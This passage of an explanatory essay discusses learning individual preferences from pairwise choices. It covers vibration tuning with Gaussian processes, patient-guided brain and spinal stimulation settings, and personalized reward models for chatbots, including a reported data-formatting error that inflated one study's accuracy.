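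The average can also be the fairest choice when one product has to serve everyone. A hospital kitchen with a single pot can't give Ana 2 and Ben 8. If their losses are squared and comparable, a soup at 5 minimizes both their average loss and the loss of whoever is worse off. If they are fussy, they will both barely like it, and the kitchen may do better to alternate between soups at 2 and 8.

Average liking may also be a better target than people's own descriptions of their ideal. *Maximizing overall liking results in a superior product to minimizing deviations* compared choosing the coffee-flavored milk recipe with the highest overall liking to choosing the one that people rated closest to their ideal on each quality, with the fewest complaints of "too little" or "too much". The first method gave the better product. Both methods used one recipe for everyone, so the study doesn't show that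 one recipe beats several.

Optimizing for the average can do less harm when people are offered a choice. In a 2025 study of sustainable food, Thomas and colleagues redesigned a 36-dish menu for a hypothetical restaurant. Language models alone removed all the meat, which made people less satisfied. When the team combined a language model with software that searches for the best set of dishes, the emissions from people's choices fell by 79% and average satisfaction held steady. The average could hold steady even if a few people lost the only dish they liked.

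The average recipe can suit individuals better than personal recipes if the company knows little about their tastes. Suppose each tasting gives an estimate of Ana's favorite sweetness with an error variance of 9. After n tastings, a soup made to her estimated favorite has an expected loss of 9/n, while the average soup has an expected loss of V across all customers. If V is 1, the company needs more than nine tastings per person before personal recipes do better. If V is 9, as it was for the two groups, two tastings are enough. A weighted combination of the average and Ana's estimated favorite does better than either. It starts near the average and moves towards her estimated favorite as she tastes more soups.

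## Learning one person's preferences: touch and nerve stimulation

The food company has to cook every soup that Ana tries, so learning her favorite is slow. A device that produces vibrations or electrical pulses can create a new sensation as soon as a program changes a few numbers, so a separate model for each person is much more practical.

The person who feels the sensation is usually also the one who will use the device, so her choices don't have to predict anyone else's. This removes most reasons to answer dishonestly. Her answers aren't weighed against other people's, so she gains nothing by exaggerating, and if she answers at random she ends up with a worse setting. A paid participant who returns the device after an hour has less reason to be careful.

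### Forty choices on a game controller

The vibrations that Zhang and colleagues tested had four settings: strength, motor balance, and the rate and length of the pulses. With only ten levels of each setting there would be 10,000 vibrations and almost 50 million pairs. A person who makes 40 choices can try very few of them, so the system has to generalize. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a score for every possible setting, along with how uncertain each estimate is. The model assumes that similar settings have similar scores. Before any choices, the correlation between the scores of two settings a distance d apart is

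exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades. At a distance of ℓ the correlation is 0.61, and at 3ℓ it is 0.01. A choice therefore reveals a lot about similar vibrations and almost nothing about very different ones.

After each comparison, the system updates its scores to fit all the choices so far, taking into account how confident the person was on the scale from 1 to 5. It uses a probit formula, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but based on the normal distribution:

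P(A over B) = Φ((f_A − f_B) / √(2λ² + σ_c²))

Here f_A and f_B are the scores of vibrations A and B, and λ allows for errors that have nothing to do with confidence. The noise σ_c depends on the person's confidence, falling from 9 for "very unsure" to 0.01 for "very sure". If A's score is higher by 1 and we ignore λ, the formula gives A a 54% chance of being chosen at confidence 1, 72% at confidence 3 and nearly 100% at confidence 5. An unsure choice therefore barely changes the scores, while a confident one can change them a lot. The system uses the same noise values for everyone, so if someone marks 5 out of habit, it treats even their careless choices as nearly certain.

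The system picks the next pair with the largest expected information gain, meaning the pair for which the answer should most reduce uncertainty about the person's scores. Pairs with a predicted 50–50 split can differ in how useful they are. Suppose Ana definitely prefers one of two vibrations, but the system gives each an equal chance of being her favorite. Her answer then provides one bit, the information in a fair coin flip. If it is already certain that she can't tell the two apart, her answer is random and provides no information about her scores. Expected information gain favors the first pair because it subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if her scores were known exactly.

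The system could instead concentrate on vibrations close to the best one so far. That would probably find a good setting sooner, but Zhang and colleagues wanted a map of the whole range. If a phone maker later limits vibration strength, the system can use the map to recommend the best setting within that limit without asking more questions.

### What 92% accuracy means

The 13 participants took an average of 12 minutes and 43 seconds to make the 40 comparisons. The system then correctly predicted 48 of their 52 choices (92.3%) in a final test, which had only four questions per person.

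The questions were also fairly easy. One compared the vibration that had the highest estimated score with the worst of a small sample, and another compared it with a middling one. A third used two very different vibrations with a large predicted difference. The last repeated the middling comparison with the sides swapped, which helps catch careless answers but adds little new evidence about the model. None tested whether the system could order two vibrations that a person liked almost equally.

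Participants also used sliders to create their own favorite vibrations. On average, the person's model ranked the best of these above 81% of all possible settings. This shows that the model had learned something, but it still ranked about a fifth of all settings above the one the person had made. The model may have been too coarse, or people may not have found their real favorites with the sliders.

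Participants rated their satisfaction with the recommended vibration at 6.5 out of 7, but they knew the system had chosen it for them. Zhang and colleagues did not report a blind comparison with a standard vibration, or how well one participant's model predicted another's choices. If nearly everyone dislikes the harshest vibrations, a single model for all 13 people could have passed much of the test.

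### When the hand gets used to it

The method assumes that a person's preferences stay the same throughout the session. But skin becomes less sensitive during prolonged vibration, so the same setting may feel weaker after ten minutes. Suppose Ana likes a sensation of intensity 50, which a vibration strength of 0.5 produces when her hand is fresh. If her hand loses a fifth of its sensitivity, she needs a strength of 0.625 for the same sensation. A system that relies on her later choices will recommend about that strength, which will feel like 62.5 the next morning, when her hand has recovered.

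Comparing two vibrations side by side doesn't solve this problem, because both feel weaker. Confidence ratings don't help either, since Ana can still be sure of her choice. The system could repeat some early pairs at the end and again on another day. If her choices change consistently in one direction, it should give more weight to those she made with a rested hand.

Preferences also depend on what someone is doing. A person who enjoys a faint buzz on the sofa may not notice it on a bicycle, and may want a collision warning to be unpleasant. The study did not test such situations, so its models describe how people like a controller to feel while they sit and compare vibrations.

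Engineers have used similar comparisons to adjust exoskeletons, motorized frames that move the wearer's legs. In 2020, a team at the California Institute of Technology had six able-bodied people compare ways of walking that differed in six features, such as the length and duration of each step. These testers can report what feels comfortable to them, but a person with paralyzed legs may notice different things, such as a loss of balance or pressure on the upper body. The people who need the device would therefore have to make their own comparisons.

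### The frequency that patients preferred

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain. Adjusting the pulses to a patient can take 50 hours or more. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of choosing the pulse frequency for two patients.

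A motorized handle turned each patient's forearm back and forth and measured how strongly the arm resisted. A program used these measurements to search for the stimulation frequency that produced the least rigidity. After each change, the patient also said whether the current or the previous setting felt better, considering both symptoms and side effects. Each patient made 11 such choices, and the researchers fitted a Gaussian process to them.

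| | Frequency with least rigidity | Preferred frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 155 Hz, the highest this patient could tolerate | 70 Hz |
| Patient 2 | 185 Hz, the highest tested | 89 Hz |

Both patients preferred a frequency far below the one that reduced arm rigidity most. They lost less of that reduction than the difference in frequency might lead one to expect, because their preferred settings were near the lowest frequencies that still provided about 80% of it.

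Side effects could explain the difference. High frequencies can make it harder to find words, and stimulation can change a patient's mood. The patient may notice these effects when an examiner doesn't, and the handle can't measure them.

The preferred frequencies are rough estimates, though, because eleven choices are few and the program had selected the settings to provide information about rigidity, not preference. Patients also had to compare each setting with one they had felt about five minutes earlier. Each setting had only four minutes to take effect before the measurement, so the choices couldn't reflect benefits or side effects that develop over weeks.

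When a patient prefers a different setting from the one with the best handle measurement, there is good reason to let the patient choose among settings that work reasonably well. Rigidity is only one symptom, and doctors reduce it to make the patient's life better. Choosing 155 Hz for the first patient would improve the measurement at the expense of things the patient cares about.

But what a patient prefers after a few minutes may not be in their long-term interest. A setting that made someone unusually elated might win every comparison and still lead to reckless decisions, and the patient might not notice the change. A sensible compromise is for the doctor to set safety limits and a minimum benefit, and let the patient choose within them. If the minimum were three quarters of the largest reduction in rigidity, both patients' preferred settings would probably qualify. The doctor should check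 again after some weeks and also ask the patient's family.

Repeated checks would be necessary anyway because the disease changes. Each patient had two visits, 4.5 months apart for one and 9 months apart for the other. At the second visit, the first patient's arm was stiffer and the second patient's was less stiff, although the usual clinical score had not changed. The general relation between frequency and rigidity stayed similar, but the researchers recorded preferences only at the second visit, so nobody knows whether preferences changed between visits.

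### Tuning a stimulator for pain

A patient's report is the standard that any other measure of pain has to match, so there isn't even an imperfect measuring device like the handle. In *Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization*, Dastin-van Rijn, König and colleagues (2021) describe a 45-year-old woman with severe facial pain after several strokes. Many drugs had failed, so surgeons placed electrodes on two areas of her brain, one that controls movement and one involved in attention and memory.

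For each combination of pulse frequency and pulse length, the patient first picked the strength she liked best, then compared the result with earlier settings. The researchers turned her rankings into pairwise choices and fitted a Gaussian process to them to help find the next setting to try. She tested 21 settings for the movement area in 32 comparisons, and 17 for the other area in 72. She rated her pain 8.5 out of 10 at the start, 2 with the best setting for the movement area, and 0 with the best setting for the other area. In a blinded test, stimulating both areas together gave her the most reliable relief. A month later, she reported that her pain had never risen above 2.

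The improvement was large, but the study had only one patient and no comparison group. Her expectations, the operation itself and natural changes in her pain may all have contributed. The researchers also acknowledge they can't show that the search found the best setting. The blinded test is the strongest evidence that stimulation mattered, because she didn't know which settings she was comparing.

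Safety is a bigger concern here than with a game controller. A program designed to gather information tends to propose settings that haven't been tried on the person, and some may be harmful. During testing, the woman experienced twitching, numbness and difficulty speaking. The team began by finding a safe range of stimulation strengths, monitored her brain for signs of seizures and tested her memory. The program also gave lower priority to settings that used a lot of energy. In the Parkinson's study, a specialist entered every frequency by hand and could stop the stimulation immediately.

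A third kind of stimulator sends pulses to the spinal cord, and many patients feel them as tingling. In *Exploratory evaluation of spinal cord stimulation with dynamic pulse patterns*, Zhu, Esteller and colleagues (2024) had 13 people with chronic pain rate steady pulses and pulses that varied over time. The researchers, most of whom worked for the manufacturer Boston Scientific, compared each person's highest rating for each type. On comfort, the two types tied for seven people, varying pulses scored higher for four, and steady pulses scored higher for two.

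The comparison favored the varying pulses, because patients tested them 63 times and steady pulses only 19 times, giving the varying pulses more chances to get a high rating by luck. Patients rated how much they expected each pattern to help during a single visit, so the study doesn't show which pattern would relieve their pain at home. But it does illustrate why a personal model might be useful. Some patients find the tingling unpleasant and others find it reassuring, and Zhu and colleagues note that a patient's preference can change over time.

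### Sharing data without averaging people

Forty choices may be enough for four settings, but they are too few for a device with 50. A company could ask fewer questions by using what it has learned from other people, without having to average their preferences.

One method sorts people into groups and fits a reward model to each group. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assigns each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices. More groups can represent more kinds of taste, but each model then has less data. If 100 people make 40 choices each, two equal groups provide 2,000 choices per model, and 50 equal groups provide 80. Grouping also works poorly for people whose tastes fall between groups.

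A low-rank model avoids fixed groups by treating each person's taste as a mixture of a few shared features:

r_i(x) = w_i1·f_1(x) + w_i2·f_2(x) + … + w_iK·f_K(x)

r_i(x) is person i's score for option x. The features f_1 to f_K are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w. Suppose one feature measures how strong a vibration is and another how sharp it is. Vibration X has a strength of 2 and a sharpness of 1, while vibration Y has a strength of 0.5 and a sharpness of 1. Ana's weights are −1 and 1, so she scores X at −1 and Y at 0.5. Ben's weights are 1 and 0.5, so he scores X at 2.5 and Y at 1. Ana prefers Y and Ben prefers X, but data from both can help the model learn the features.

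A complete table of how much each of 1,000 people likes each of 10,000 vibrations has 10 million entries. A model with five features uses only five numbers for each person and five for each vibration, or 55,000 in total. In practice, the features are usually calculated from the vibration's settings, which requires even fewer numbers.

For a new person, the company keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. Park and colleagues show that, once many people's data have produced good features, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(K/n), where n is the number of answers from the new person. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The weights can only recombine the features the model already has. If Ana has nerve damage that makes one particular rhythm painful, and no feature distinguishes that rhythm, more answers from her won't help.

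To learn the features, it is better to ask many people than to ask a few people many questions. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analyze how accurately a sample of m people with n answers each shows a model's error in the whole population. The variance of that estimate is

(W/n + B) / m

where W is the variation within a person and B is the variation between people. If both are 1, asking 1,000 people one question each gives a variance of 0.002. Asking 20 people 50 questions each gives 0.051, about 25 times as much. But a single answer from each person can't separate a lasting preference from a random choice, so the company also needs some people to answer more often.

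### Does the personal part help?

Research on low-rank models has mostly involved chatbot replies. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) estimated a new user's weights from 10 to 20 answers, choosing each question to reduce uncertainty about that user. People preferred the personalized replies to GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from personalization, because people might also have preferred replies adjusted to someone else's taste over GPT-4o's defaults.

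In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a low-rank model on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries. With about four answers from each new user, the model predicted 71% of choices, compared with 61% for a single reward model for everyone.

That result didn't hold up. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a formatting error in the program that Bose and colleagues had released. The program stored the chosen reply as plain text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected reply without learning anything about anyone's preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the general reward model the method started from. They report that correspondence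 with Bose and colleagues indicated that the error had affected the published figures.

Eldagla and colleagues then built their own version, in which a person's weights are the sum of a shared part and a personal part. They tested it on PRISM and on 200 people from another dataset, Community Alignment, who had typically made about 225 choices each. On Community Alignment, the full model was 3 percentage points more accurate than the general reward model. Removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the gain came from what people had in common. For new users, adding a personal part never improved the predictions, and with only five answers it made them about a point less accurate.

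The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong enough. In artificial data where simulated users often had opposite tastes, one shared model predicted 52% of choices correctly, while models of individual users predicted 91%. The researchers also added artificial preferences to the PRISM data and recovered them. They note that real people may have preferences that are weaker or that the model's features don't capture.

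There is some evidence of such preferences in the same Community Alignment data. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that raters disagreed most about whether a reply should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each rater a personal weight for this feature alone improved predictions by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations. The gain is small, but it came from one feature, chosen because raters disagreed about it, which may be why a few answers were enough. The developer can also see what the system is personalizing, and could let it adapt the layout of replies but not their politics.

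These findings show that a model with a separate set of weights for each person may have learned nothing about how those people differ. Personal models of touch might still work, because a company can give everyone the same vibrations, which makes their choices easier to compare than those of chatbot users, who often discuss different subjects. People's hands also differ physically, which could give a model real differences to learn.

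### Ana's setting or Ben's

Swapping people's models directly tests whether it matters whose preferences a model has learned. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a test in which several methods each picked the best of 64 generated texts for a user. When the researchers gave each method another user's fitted weights or examples, the quality of the chosen texts barely changed, by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

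This could be because the methods were poor at learning preferences, not because there was nothing to learn. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the reply that suits a particular person. The best general model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area, well short of the near-perfect accuracy that the paper describes as achievable.

A similar swap would partly make up for the lack of an outside check on a model of one person. Nobody else can feel Ana's vibration, and if the company asks whether she likes the recommended setting, she may say yes to be polite. The company could instead wait a day, then have her compare the setting recommended for her with the one recommended for Ben 12 times, in random order and without labels. If she had no preference, there would be only about a 2% chance of her picking her own setting at least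 10 times. Choosing it that often would be good evidence that the system had learned something about her that wasn't equally true of Ben.

If she chose the two settings about equally often, the system might have failed, or she and Ben might like the same things. Comparing both settings with a standard vibration would help distinguish these explanations. For a brain stimulator, doctors would have to confirm that another patient's setting was safe before trying it, and often it wouldn't be. They could instead compare the new setting with the patient's previous one, and repeat the comparison at later visits to see whether the patient still preferred the new one.
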